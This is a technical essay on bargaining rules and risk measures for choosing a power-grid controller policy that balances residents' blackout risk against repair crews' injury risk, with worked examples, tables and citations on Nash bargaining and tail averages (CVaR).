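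*Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) shows why randomising can help, using the example of a commuter who can cycle to work or take a train that a strike often delays. She wants a probability above 90 per cent of arriving within 40 time units, and an average journey below 27 units. No fixed plan meets both targets, but she can meet them by choosing at random between always waiting for the train and trying it twice before cycling.

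She makes this choice once, before setting out. Main and Randour prove that for a broad class of objectives, including all satisfaction probabilities, a single draw at the start among deterministic policies is enough to obtain any achievable combination. The draw needs at most one more policy than there are objectives, so two parties need at most three. A point on the frontier needs only two, because the frontier consists of line segments.

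The verifier therefore only needs to check deterministic policies, and the figures for any lottery over them can be found by averaging. But A, B, C and the lotteries over them cover only part of the achievable set, so a search of the whole model might find something better for both parties.

### Finding the bargain in the set

Let pᵢ be party i's satisfaction probability under a policy and dᵢ its satisfaction probability under the fallback. Taking logarithms leaves the Nash choice unchanged and turns the product of the gains pᵢ − dᵢ into a sum:

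maximise Σᵢ log(pᵢ − dᵢ).

Each pᵢ is linear in the unknowns y and the logarithm is concave (its graph bends downwards), so the sum is concave too. A solver that climbs uphill from any starting point with positive gains therefore cannot get stuck on a lower peak. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this formulation with expected rewards in place of gains. Its unknowns range over candidate transition probabilities as well as actions, so there are infinitely many, but an equivalent problem with few unknowns can be solved efficiently.

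To check a proposed policy, we score every other policy against it. A policy's score is the sum of its gains, each divided by the proposed policy's gain for the same party. If no score exceeds the number of parties, the proposed policy is the Nash choice even with lotteries allowed. B gives each party a gain of 0.07, so A scores 0.09/0.07 + 0.04/0.07, or about 1.86, and C scores about 1.71. Neither exceeds 2, so B remains the Nash choice when the parties may use lotteries.

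The test works because mixing in a little of any policy that scored above 2 would raise the sum of logarithms. An engineer can also use the test to search for the bargaining solution, by repeatedly finding the policy with the highest score, mixing it in and updating the weights. Finding that policy means maximising a weighted sum of satisfaction probabilities, and Etessami and colleagues point out that standard iterative methods can do this. In its call for proposals, ARIA asked for methods that find the bargaining solution in a reasonable number of iterations, and this is a simple candidate.

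The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can be computed using only linear programs. One program per party finds that party's largest gain, and a final program maximises the fraction t such that every party gets at least t times its largest gain.

Existing model checkers optimise other criteria. *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2018) extends the PRISM-games tool to compute Nash equilibria for two groups with different objectives. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. It differs from the Nash bargaining rule and suits situations in which each group controls some of the actions, but the grid has only one controller.

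The tool selects an equilibrium with the largest sum of the two objectives. For a single controller this is the utilitarian rule, and the fallback only excludes policies that leave somebody worse off than the fallback would. Parker also describes a later criterion, social fairness, which minimises the difference between the players' objectives. Used alone on the grid, this criterion would rate the present system as highly as B, because both treat the two parties equally. None of the criteria in Parker's survey is a bargaining rule, so an engineer who wants one will probably have to write the outer loop around the model checker.

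### The grid with lotteries allowed

The Kalai–Smorodinsky mixture of A and B comes from a single equation. If q is the chance of drawing A, the residents' gain is 0.07 + 0.02q and the crews' gain is 0.07 − 0.03q. Dividing each by that party's largest gain and equating the two fractions gives

(0.07 + 0.02q) / 0.0999 = (0.07 − 0.03q) / 0.07.

The solution is q ≈ 0.476, or about 48 per cent A. The chance of a long blackout is then 0.020 and the chance of an injury 0.044, and each party gets about 80 per cent of its largest gain.

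The crews may object that nobody works under a risk of 0.044, because after the draw they face either 0.06 or 0.03 for the whole year. Crews who care only whether an injury happens have no reason to mind, as with the residents' coin toss between A and C. But if the union requires the deployed policy to have an injury risk of at most 0.05, the average meets that limit, while the draw selects the 0.06 policy, which exceeds it, nearly half the time. The parties need to decide beforehand whether such a limit applies to the average risk or to the risk of the policy drawn. They also need a draw that everybody can observe and a commitment from the loser not to reopen the deal.

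*Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) makes a related distinction for long-run averages. Expected values matter to someone interested in the average behaviour of many copies of a system, while someone interested in a single execution cares about the probability that it turns out well. An operator who ran A on twenty-four of fifty similar grids and B on the other twenty-six would see something close to the average, but residents with one grid and one year would not.

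Drawing again every week would spread the risk more evenly. If weekly risks are constant and independent, weekly draws with the same odds give a yearly injury risk of about 0.0444, negligibly different from the 0.0443 for a single draw. But a controller that keeps switching between A and B is a new policy, which the verifier would have to check separately because B may leave undone repairs that A depends on.

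A party might instead want the rule to multiply what the parties actually receive in each run, and then average the products. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that this version is much harder to compute when rewards accumulate over a run. Even if the result of every action is certain, the problem is as hard as dividing indivisible goods among people to maximise the product of their utilities, for which, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best answer. The product of expected rewards does not have this difficulty. For pass/fail requirements, averaging the products is easy too, because the product in a run is 1 if both requirements hold and 0 otherwise. The average is then the probability of meeting both, which does not depend on the fallback.

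### Choosing the fallback

The natural fallback is the present system, since it is what the parties will have if the talks fail. Dalrymple used the same comparison when he aimed to improve on the performance and robustness of "existing operations". This fallback can weaken the bargaining position of a party that is badly off today. Suppose that the present system had an injury risk of 0.30 and that the residents' figure stayed at 0.10. The Nash rule would then select C, which has the highest injury risk of the three policies. Any of the three would be a large improvement for the crews, so the differences between them would change the crews' gain by a smaller proportion.

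This may fairly predict how desperate workers bargain, but it is a poor reason for a regulator to give them the most dangerous policy. The regulator could set the crews' fallback at the level of safety the law already requires, whether or not the present system reaches it.

If the new controller replaces an old one, "no deployment" means keeping the present system. For a new installation, it means having no system at all. Suppose a power company is considering a line to a valley that has never had mains electricity. Without an agreement there is no line, so the line has no outages and nobody gets hurt repairing it. Any policy with some risk then leaves both parties worse off by their own requirements, and even a perfect policy only equals the fallback. There is therefore no gain for the bargaining rule to divide.

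A program that multiplies gains without checking their signs can hide this problem. If the harm probabilities in the fallback are zero, B's gains are both −0.03. Their product is positive and is the largest of the three, so the program would report B as the winner. The rules should be applied only to policies that leave nobody below the fallback, and here there are none.

The residents of the valley presumably want electricity and the crews want the work, but neither requirement covers these benefits. The utilities have to include them, for example in a single score that weighs benefit against risk. They are also needed if only one party has a perfectly safe fallback. Shutting down the whole existing grid would reduce the crews' injury risk to zero, so crews who care only about injuries would veto A, B and C.

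The third candidate is the "do nothing" counterfactual, which ARIA's example specifications use as the baseline for harm. Ammann does not propose it as a fallback for bargaining. No party would get an idle controller if the talks failed, and an idle controller may be far worse than the present system. Suppose nobody rerouted power around damaged lines, so crews had to repair every fault by hand in the storm. If we assign this case invented risks of 0.15 for a long blackout and 0.30 for an injury, the Nash rule selects A, whereas it selects B when the present system is the fallback. Parties who would never face the idle grid have little reason to accept a bargain that depends on how bad it would be.

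### How far the fallback moves the result

Suppose that the residents' present blackout risk is 0.04 instead of 0.10. A then gives residents a gain of 0.03 and crews a gain of 0.04, for a product of 0.0012. B gives gains of 0.01 and 0.07, for a product of 0.0007, and C's product is about 0.0008. The Nash choice moves from B to A, although the policies themselves have not changed. With lotteries, the Nash rule chooses the probability q of A that maximises (0.01 + 0.02q)(0.07 − 0.03q), which gives a 92 per cent chance of A and an 8 per cent chance of B. The table repeats the calculation for other values of the residents' present risk, with the crews' fixed at 0.10.

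| Residents' present risk | Nash choice from the list | Nash choice with lotteries | Blackout risk with lotteries | Injury risk with lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | B | B | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 0.06 | B | 42% A, 58% B | 0.022 | 0.043 |
| 0.04 | A | 92% A, 8% B | 0.012 | 0.058 |
| 0.015 | C | 75% C, 25% A | 0.003 | 0.075 |

If residents start with a safer grid, the bargain gives them a safer grid and leaves the crews worse off. Under B the residents' risk would fall only from 0.04 to 0.03, so they would lose little by refusing it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also shifts in the residents' favour, choosing A from the list or, if lotteries are allowed, a lottery with an 81 per cent chance of A. The utilitarian rule still chooses B when the present risk is 0.04, because a change in the fallback alters every policy's sum by the same amount.

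Residents therefore benefit from a low estimate of their present risk, and the evidence may not show what that risk is. A decade without a long blackout has a probability of about 0.66 if the yearly risk is 0.04 and about 0.35 if it is 0.10, so a clean record would be unsurprising in either case. The operator will probably have to model the present system as carefully as the new policies, and if that yields only an upper limit on the present risk, the gains calculated from it are upper limits too. Without lotteries, however, the parties may not need an exact figure, because the Nash rule selects B from the list whenever the residents' present risk is above about 0.057, A between about 0.020 and 0.057, and C below that.

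## Which changes of scale alter the bargained choice

Once the parties have agreed on a list of policies and a fallback, the only remaining input is their utility scales. A party can change its scale without changing how it ranks the policies. Changing the units doesn't affect the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky choices but can alter the utilitarian and egalitarian ones. A nonlinear change to one party's scale can alter all four.

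### Changes of units

An affine change turns a party's utility u into au + b, where a is positive. If the fallback has utility d, the party's gain becomes (au + b) − (ad + b), which equals a(u − d). The constant cancels and only the multiplier remains. Each party may have its own a and b, and the proofs take one line each:

- Nash: every policy's product of gains grows by the same factor, a₁a₂, so the policy with the largest product stays the same.
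- Kalai–Smorodinsky: a party's gain and its largest possible gain both grow by the factor a, so the ratio between them stays the same.

The utilitarian rule adds the parties' gains and the egalitarian rule compares them, so changing one party's multiplier can change the choice. Suppose residents report their satisfaction probabilities in per cent while crews report fractions. The residents' gains from A, B and C are then 9, 7 and 9.99, and the crews' are still 0.04, 0.07 and 0.02. The utilitarian rule selects C, because the crews' figures hardly affect the sum. The egalitarian rule selects B, because the crews always have the smaller gain. If the crews use per cent and the residents use fractions, the utilitarian rule selects B and the egalitarian rule selects C.

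Much smaller multipliers can change the utilitarian choice. If the residents' utilities are multiplied by k, the rule selects B when k is below 1.5, A when k is between 1.5 and about 2.02, and C when k is higher. Someone who thinks a blackout is slightly more than twice as bad as an injury would therefore choose C, the policy with the most injuries.

The same issue arises when researchers measure people's preferences. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked each participant about 40 questions to learn how they weigh outcomes such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after surgery. The answers compare pairs of outcomes, so they determine a person's weights only up to a positive multiplier. The paper uses two conventions to fix the multiplier, making either the weights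 or their squares add up to 1.

The two conventions rank policies identically for one person but can rank them differently when utilities are summed over several people. Suppose one participant cares only about the first of two outcomes and another cares equally about both. Their summed weights have a ratio of 3 to 1 under the first convention and about 2.4 to 1 under the second. A policy that gives up one unit of the first outcome for 2.7 units of the second would therefore lower the sum under the first convention and raise it under the second.

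Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, explain why Nash required invariance to affine changes. Two von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions, which value a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, represent the same preferences over lotteries exactly when one is an affine change of the other. A rule that depends only on those preferences must therefore ignore such changes. They also point out that the condition applies even when the stakes themselves change. Suppose two people who value money linearly bargain over 50 poker chips worth one cent each. If the chips become worth two cents each to the second person, the new problem is the old one with that person's utilities doubled, so the Nash rule must divide the chips as before.

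The egalitarian choice is unaffected by a different set of changes. Safra and Samet (2004) note in *An ordinal solution to bargaining problems with many players* that it stays the same under any increasing change of scale, even a nonlinear one, if every party's utility undergoes the same change. On the grid, where both parties have the same fallback utility, squaring every gain leaves the egalitarian, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky choices at B but moves the utilitarian choice to C.

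### The division of one unit

In the pie example from the opening section, the first party values its share x at x, and the second values the rest at √(1 − x). The second party's curved scale ranks larger shares above smaller ones, as a linear scale would. But because √0.25 = 0.5, the second party is indifferent between a guaranteed quarter of the pie and a coin toss for all or nothing. A party with a linear scale would need a guaranteed half to be indifferent.

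The Nash rule maximizes the product x√(1 − x), or equivalently its logarithm, log x + ½ log(1 − x). The maximum is where 1/x = 1/(2(1 − x)), so the first party gets two thirds, compared with the half it would get against a linear party. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule requires x = √(1 − x). Squaring both sides gives x² + x − 1 = 0, so the first party gets x = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

A more sharply curved scale gives the second party a smaller share. If the second party values its share at (1 − x)ʰ, the Nash rule gives the first party 1/(1 + h). With h = 0.1, that is about 0.91, compared with about 0.84 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

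### The theorem on risk aversion

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that this pattern is general. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, restate the theorem under these conditions:

1. Two parties bargain over a divisible good, and each cares only about its own share.
2. If they fail to agree, each gets nothing for certain, which is its worst outcome.
3. Both utilities are smooth, increasing and strictly concave, and represent preferences over lotteries that obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
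4. One party's utility u₀ is replaced by φ(u₀), where φ is increasing and strictly concave. This makes the party more averse to every risk.

The opponent then gets a larger share under both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rules.

For the Nash rule, the proof depends on the percentage by which a party's utility rises when its share grows by one per cent. Rausser and Simon show that replacing one party with another brings a larger share exactly when this percentage, measured at the old division, is higher for the newcomer. A concave change to a party's utility lowers the percentage, for example from 1 to ½ when a linear utility becomes a square root. For the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, a concave curve that runs from 0 to 1 lies above the straight line, so the party reaches any given fraction of its largest utility with a smaller share.

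Attitudes to risk can affect a division that involves no risk. Volij and Winter report Roth's explanation, which is that each party faces a risk that the talks will fail. Rausser and Simon find that, under the Nash rule, a party's attitude to a risk matters only if the risk involves outcomes worse than the one the party would get. They also construct an example in which one party is more cautious than another about every gamble except those that may end in no agreement or something nearly as bad, yet gets better terms. A regulator who asked residents only about small differences between reliable grids would therefore not know whether their caution weakens their bargaining position.

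According to Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, a more risk-averse party gets better terms when the possible agreements are lotteries that may leave it worse off than the fallback, because the other party must compensate it for the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the fallback is a certain 10-hour outage. Policy M has a 10 per cent chance of a 20-hour outage and policy N a 5 per cent chance, with no outage otherwise. The crews gain 5 from M and 4 from N. If residents measure their loss in hours, they gain 8 from M and 9 from N, and the Nash rule selects M because the product of the two parties' gains is 40, against 36 for N. If residents measure their loss in squared hours, which makes them more risk-averse, they gain 60 from M and 80 from N, and the rule selects N, which they prefer, by 320 to 300.

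A party that cares only whether its requirement holds has just two outcomes, so its attitude to risk plays no part. But a curve can still enter through the wording of the requirement. Suppose the controller will run for 25 years and that the yearly risks are constant and independent. Residents might demand no long blackout in the whole period, while the crews keep a requirement about a single year. The residents' satisfaction probabilities become the 25th powers of the old ones:

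| Policy | Residents' satisfaction probability over 25 years | Residents' gain | Crews' one-year gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.778 | 0.706 | 0.04 | 0.0282 |
| B | 0.467 | 0.395 | 0.07 | 0.0277 |
| C | 0.998 | 0.926 | 0.02 | 0.0185 |
| Present system | 0.072 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The residents' ranking is unchanged, but the Nash rule now narrowly selects A, and so does the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. If the crews also ask for 25 years without an injury, both rules select B again. The parties should therefore agree on the period before anyone computes a utility.

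### Raising one party's gains to a power

The simplest curved change raises the residents' gain r to a power g and leaves the crews' gain c alone, so the Nash rule maximises rᵍc. A overtakes B when (0.09/0.07)ᵍ exceeds 0.07/0.04, at g ≈ 2.23. C overtakes A when (0.0999/0.09)ᵍ exceeds 0.04/0.02, at g ≈ 6.64. The rule chooses B for every g below about 2.23. Lowering g below 1 doesn't change the choice, because B is already the residents' least preferred policy on the list. The table gives each product as a multiple of B's.

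| Power g | A | B | C | Nash choice | Residents' bargaining weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.34 | B | 33% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.41 | B | 50% |
| 3 | 1.21 | 1 | 0.83 | A | 75% |
| 8 | 4.27 | 1 | 4.92 | C | 89% |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky choice also changes with g, but at different thresholds. The rule selects B for g below about 1.57, A for g between about 1.57 and 12, and C for larger g.

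The last column of the table follows from the fact that raising the residents' gains to a power is equivalent to changing their bargaining weight. The weighted Nash rule, which economists use to give parties unequal influence, maximises rʷc¹⁻ʷ, where w is the residents' weight. Taking the 1/(1 − w)-th power of this expression turns it into rᵍc, with g = w/(1 − w), and does not change which policy wins. Raising the residents' gains to the power 3 is therefore the same as giving them three quarters of the total weight. B wins while the residents' weight is below about 69 per cent, A wins from there up to about 87 per cent, and C wins above that.

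For a party with a pass/fail requirement and ordinary expected-utility preferences, the power cannot represent an attitude to risk, so it has to be justified as a weight. One could argue that residents deserve more weight because there are more of them, but this would drop Nash's condition that parties in identical positions receive the same. The weight can also change without anyone mentioning it, for example if the residents are represented by three district councils with the same requirement and the same risks. The Nash product then becomes r³c and A wins, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky choice stays at B because repeating a fraction does not change the minimum. The rule for who counts as a party is therefore part of the scale, and any party that can influence it has a reason to do so.

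### Rules based on rankings alone

Two parties could avoid the problems with curves by using a rule based only on their rankings, but Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that no such rule is both efficient and even-handed. Safra and Samet sketch the proof, which can be given with the pie example.

Suppose both parties start with linear scales, so that a division gives them utilities x and 1 − x. Suppose we then replace the first party's utility x by x², and the second party's utility y by 1 − (1 − y)². Both changes are increasing, so neither party's ranking changes. The division that gave x and 1 − x now gives x² and 1 − x². These still add up to 1, so the set of available utility pairs is unchanged, and so is the fallback. A rule that depends only on the available utility pairs and the fallback must pick the same pair as before. A rule that depends only on rankings must pick the same division as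 before, which now gives the first party x² instead of x. A rule can meet both requirements only if x = x², which means one party gets everything.

Kıbrıs (2004), in *Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments*, states that for two parties, every bargaining rule that always leaves both better off than the fallback must depend on more than how each party ranks the outcomes.

For three parties, unlike two, Shapley found a rule that uses only rankings, is efficient and treats the parties alike. It starts at the fallback and finds a point where moving any one party to its fallback utility, while the other two keep theirs, gives a result exactly on the Pareto frontier. This point then replaces the fallback and the search repeats. When three parties divide one unit, the points are (½, ½, ½), (¼, ¼, ¼), (⅜, ⅜, ⅜) and so on, approaching a third each. Bending one party's scale without changing its rankings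 would not change the division. With two parties, the same procedure alternates endlessly between the fallback and the impossible outcome in which each gets everything.

Kıbrıs proves that for three parties this rule, the Shapley–Shubik rule, is the only efficient and symmetric one that depends on rankings alone and meets a weakened form of Nash's independence condition. Safra and Samet extended it to larger groups. *A family of ordinal solutions to bargaining problems with many players* (Samet and Safra, 2005) constructs a continuum of efficient and symmetric rules that depend only on rankings, so parties who rely on rankings still have to choose among rules. All of these rules need a continuous frontier, and getting one on the grid would require computing the achievable combinations for the whole model.

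Shapley's argument does not apply to a short list, because there is no continuous frontier to map onto itself. *Bargaining over a finite set of alternatives* discusses one rule for this case, the Unanimity Compromise, which scores each option by its position in each party's ranking and picks the option with the highest minimum score across the parties. If the score counts the options a party ranks below a given one, including the fallback, residents give C, A and B scores of 3, 2 and 1, and crews give them 1, 2 and 3, so the rule selects A.

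This result depends heavily on which policies the verifier has checked. Suppose the engineers add two slight variants of C, with blackout risks of 0.00015 and 0.0002 and injury risks of 0.0795 and 0.079. The second variant then ranks third of six for both parties and wins, so the crews' risk rises from 0.06 to 0.079. Although changing units can't affect the rule's choice, a party could still manipulate it by adding near-copies of a policy to the list.

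### Comparing gambles

Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson's 1992 version of the bargaining problem replaces the set of utility pairs with the alternatives themselves, a disagreement outcome, and each party's preferences over lotteries, as Grant and Kajii explain in *A cardinal characterization of the Rubinstein-Safra-Thomson axiomatic bargaining theory*. Agreement Y is the solution if it survives every objection. A party objects by naming another agreement X and a probability p such that it would rather have X with probability p, and the disagreement outcome otherwise, than Y for certain. The objection fails if the other party would rather have Y with probability p, and the disagreement outcome otherwise, than X for certain.

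The residents would rather gamble on A than accept B if the chance of getting A is above 0.07/0.09, or about 0.78. The crews would rather gamble on B than accept A if the chance of getting B is above 0.04/0.07, or about 0.57. If B is the proposal, the residents' objection with A therefore fails at every probability, because any chance high enough for them to gamble on A is also high enough for the crews to gamble on B. Their objection with C fails too. If A is the proposal, the crews can object with B at a probability of 0.6, and the residents have no answer, because they would rather accept B than gamble on A at that probability. B is the solution, as under the Nash product.

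The test uses only choices between gambles, so changing a party's utility units cannot affect it. It also gives the product a meaning, because the solution is the proposal whose supporters would take greater risks to defend it.

The test still makes sense for parties that violate the independence axiom. Volij and Winter apply the Nash rule to one model of such parties, Menahem Yaari's dual theory, in which people treat money linearly but transform probabilities. A prize of 1 with probability p has a value of f(p), where f rises from 0 to 1 and is convex for a cautious person. With f(p) = p², a satisfaction probability of 0.9 has a value of 0.81. A curved scale for the satisfaction probability correctly describes the preferences of residents who fit this theory.

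The theorem on risk aversion does not hold for these preferences. Volij and Winter find that when two cautious people of this kind divide money, making one of them more cautious does not change the Nash division. When both are risk-loving, the one who becomes more risk-loving gets less, whereas under expected utility we would expect that person to get more.

### Several peaks

The search for the Nash choice among lotteries relied on the achievable set being convex. Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, note that analysts typically assume a closed and convex set so that the solution exists and is unique. A curved scale can break this assumption. If two people each value a share of a pie at the square of its size, an even split gives each a utility of 0.25, but a coin toss for the whole pie gives each an expected utility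 of 0.5. The set of utilities from divisions without lotteries is therefore not convex, and allowing lotteries makes it convex. Volij and Winter observe that the Nash rule selects this coin toss for two risk-loving expected-utility maximisers.

Lotteries do not fill the gap if a party applies its scale to the average harm probability. Suppose residents count any reduction in blackout risk below 0.01 twenty times as heavily as reductions above it. Their gains from A and B stay at 0.09 and 0.07, but their gain from C becomes 0.09 + 20 × 0.0099, or 0.288. The Nash products are then 0.0036 for A, 0.0049 for B and 0.0058 for C. The best lottery, 77 per cent C and 23 per cent A, reaches about 0.0060. The product falls and then rises between B and this lottery, so a hill-climbing solver that starts near B stops at B instead of reaching the lottery.

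The choice can also jump, as when the residents' multiplier rises past about 14.2 and the best point moves from B to a mixture of A and C, raising the crews' injury risk from 0.03 to about 0.074. This happens because the bargaining objective has several peaks, which a logarithmic scale for harm can also create. Raising gains to a power cannot create them, because log rᵍ = g log r is still concave.

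Scoring a lottery by the average of its policies' scores would make the set convex again, but it would misrepresent residents who care only whether a blackout happens. A coin toss between B and C would then score 0.179, about twice as much as A, even though its blackout risk is higher (0.015 compared with 0.01). An engineer who uses a sharply curved scale on the whole grid model should therefore start the search from many points. If the choice is only among the three policies, without lotteries, comparing their products is enough.

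## Limits on harm probability, expected harm and tail averages

Curved scales usually enter a bargain through how a party states its risk requirement, since few parties would ask for one directly. A party can limit the probability of harm, or ask for low expected harm or low average harm in the worst cases. These forms can rank the same policies in opposite orders, and they lead to different bargains on the grid.

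### Definitions and an example

Let H be the harm in a run, for example the number of injured workers.

- A probability limit requires P(H > h) ≤ δ, so that harm above the level h has a chance of at most δ. With h = 0, it limits the chance of any harm at all.
- Expected harm is E[H] = Σ P(run) × H(run), the harm in each run weighted by the run's probability.
- The tail average T_e(H) is the mean harm in the worst share e of cases. In finance it is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR.

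Suppose policy U has a 2 per cent chance of causing 1 unit of harm, policy V has a 0.9 per cent chance of causing 1,000 units, and both otherwise cause none.

| Measure | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any harm | 0.02 | 0.009 |
| Within a limit of 0.01? | No | Yes |
| Expected harm | 0.02 | 9 |
| Average over the worst 5% | 0.4 | 180 |
| Average over the worst 1% | 1 | 900 |

The worst 1 per cent of cases under V consists of the 0.9 per cent with 1,000 units of harm and 0.1 per cent with none, so the average is 900 units. The probability limit accepts V and rejects U, although V's expected harm is 450 times as large, because the limit does not depend on how bad a breach is. A party could add a stricter limit for severe harm, such as at most a 0.1 per cent chance of more than 100 units, which V would fail. The societal risk curves in ARIA's call for proposals extend this idea to every level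 of severity.

The smaller e is, the more the tail average concentrates on bad cases. With e = 1 it covers all cases and equals expected harm. Anderson, Xu and Zhang (2014) analyse values of e close to zero, where the tail average approximates the worst case.

### The coherence axioms

In the late 1990s, Artzner and colleagues proposed four conditions for a measure of risk, which are now called the coherence axioms. For a measure ρ and harms X and Y, they are:

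1. Monotonicity: if X is at most Y in every run, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
2. Translation: adding a certain harm c to every run adds c to the risk.
3. Positive homogeneity: multiplying the harm in every run by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number.
4. Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y), so the risk of two harms together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

Expected harm and the tail average meet all four. A probability limit constrains value at risk, the smallest amount that harm does not exceed with a given probability. A policy meets the limit P(H > h) ≤ 0.01 exactly when its 99 per cent value at risk is at most h. Value at risk is not subadditive, as Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) point out in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*.

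Suppose two districts each run policy V, and their accidents are independent. Each has a 99 per cent value at risk of zero, because the chance of any harm is below 1 per cent. The chance that at least one of them has an accident is about 1.8 per cent, so the 99 per cent value at risk for both together is 1,000. An operator could therefore win approval for a grid that fails the limit by licensing it in two halves. The 1 per cent tail average does not have this problem. It is 900 for each district and about 1,008 for both together, well below the sum of 1,800.

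The second and third axioms ensure that changing the units of harm changes the party's utility only by an affine transformation, so the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky choices stay the same. Positive homogeneity can be disputed, because a union may think that a year with a hundred injuries is more than a hundred times as bad as a year with one. The union can still use a tail average if it first converts injury counts into a severity score, but it has to defend that score.

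### Calculating a tail average

Rockafellar and Uryasev's main result is a formula that gives the tail average without first finding the worst cases:

T_e(H) = min over α of { α + E[max(H − α, 0)] / e }.

The formula divides the average excess over a trial threshold α by e, then adds α. For V with e = 0.01 and α between 0 and 1,000, the expression is α + 0.9 × (1,000 − α), or 900 + 0.1α. Its minimum is 900, at α = 0. For U the expression is 2 − α for α between 0 and 1, so the minimum is 1, at α = 1.

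Rockafellar and Uryasev assume for simplicity that no single amount of harm has a positive probability. Pass/fail harm violates this assumption, as do U and V. Rockafellar and Uryasev define the tail average in words as the expected loss above the value at risk. V's value at risk is zero, so this definition gives 1,000 if "above" means strictly above zero and 9 if it includes zero. The formula gives the intended 900, so it is safer to use as the definition.

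The formula also helps a verifier, who can fix a convenient threshold α and bound one expected value. This works because the tail average is the minimum of the expression over α, so the expression for any single α is an upper limit on it. If the model's states record the harm so far, the linear program from the section on achievable combinations can find the best policy for the expression at a fixed α. An engineer can repeat this for a range of thresholds.

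Another advantage of the formula in finance is that if the loss is convex in the portfolio, so is the expression to be minimised, and a solver cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not global. This does not carry over to lotteries over policies. Splitting money between two assets averages their losses within each run, whereas a lottery gives each run the full harm of the policy drawn. For a fixed α the expression is linear in the lottery's probabilities, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. The tail average of a lottery is therefore at least as high as the probability-weighted average of its policies' tail averages, and often higher.

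### Tail averages for pass/fail harm

For a pass/fail requirement, H is 1 in a run that breaks the requirement and 0 in a run that meets it. Let p be the harm probability. If p is at least e, the whole of the worst share consists of breaches and the tail average is 1. If p is smaller than e, the worst share contains all the breaches and some harmless runs, so the average is p/e. Therefore

T_e = min(1, p/e).

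For α between 0 and 1, the expression is α + (1 − α)p/e, which is lowest at α = 0 if p is below e and at α = 1 if p is above e.

The scale is linear in the harm probability up to e and flat beyond it. Crews using a 5 per cent tail average therefore treat an injury risk of 0.06 as equal to certain injury. Because of this bend, a coin toss between A and B, which has an injury risk of 0.045, has a tail average of 0.9, higher than the 0.8 mean of their separate tail averages (1 and 0.6).

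Shrinking e makes more policies score equally badly, rather than making the party more sensitive to rare harm. As e approaches zero, every policy with a positive harm probability scores 1, so the party can no longer tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-ten risk.

If e is at most the fallback's harm probability, the fallback scores 1. The party's gain is then (e − p)/e for policies with p below e and zero for the others. Dividing by e only changes the units, so the Nash rule treats these policies as if the party's fallback risk were e. Suppose the crews use plain probabilities and the residents use a tail average. The residents' share e then affects the Nash choice just as their present blackout risk did earlier, and the choice moves from B to A once e falls below about 0.057. Residents who claimed to care only about the worst 3 per cent of years would improve their terms as much as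 if they had shown that their present grid has a blackout risk of only 0.03.

### The scales applied to the grid

A probability limit can serve as a utility scale on which a policy scores 1 if it meets the party's limit and 0 if it does not. Suppose residents accept a blackout risk of at most 0.01 and crews accept an injury risk of at most 0.06. Each cell in the table shows the residents' gain, followed by the crews'.

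| Scale | A | B | C | Nash choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of 0.01 and 0.06 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | A |
| Average over the worst 5% | 0.8 and 0 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.998 and 0 | B |
| Average over the worst 2% | 0.5 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.995 and 0 | None |

Only A meets both limits, with no margin on either. Limits of 0.03 for both parties would leave only B. Limits of 0.001 for residents and 0.08 for crews would leave only C, while limits of 0.02 and 0.05 would exclude all three policies. If both limits were 0.08, every policy would pass, and the parties would need another rule to choose among them.

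With a 2 per cent tail average, the crews gain nothing from any policy or lottery over policies, because even B's injury risk of 0.03 is above 0.02. Every Nash product is zero, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would have to divide by the crews' largest gain, which is also zero. The tail average treats the crews as indifferent between injury risks of 0.03 and 0.08, so a program that broke the tie in the residents' favour would deploy C, the policy most dangerous to the crews.

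Someone who has seen the table can pick a pair of limits that leaves the policy they want. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that in standard risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses the risk. It makes sense here, too, to set both the limits and the tail shares before seeing the table.

The plain probability scale measures expected harm if every breach counts as one unit of harm. The result can change if the size of the harm also counts. Suppose, with invented figures, that B sends crews out rarely but in large convoys, so an accident injures three workers, compared with one under A or C and two under the present system.

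| Policy | Expected injuries | Crews' gain | Average injuries in the worst 5% of years | Crews' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0.14 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.11 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.12 | 1 | 1 |
| Present system | 0.20 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If crews use expected injuries and residents use plain probability, the Nash products are 0.0126 for A, 0.0077 for B and 0.0120 for C, so A wins. If both use 5 per cent tail averages, the products are 0.8, 0.08 and 0.998, so C wins. The crews' tail averages are the same for A and C, because under both, every year in the worst 5 per cent has one injury. The averages would have to cover more than the worst 6 per cent of years to show that C injures people more often.
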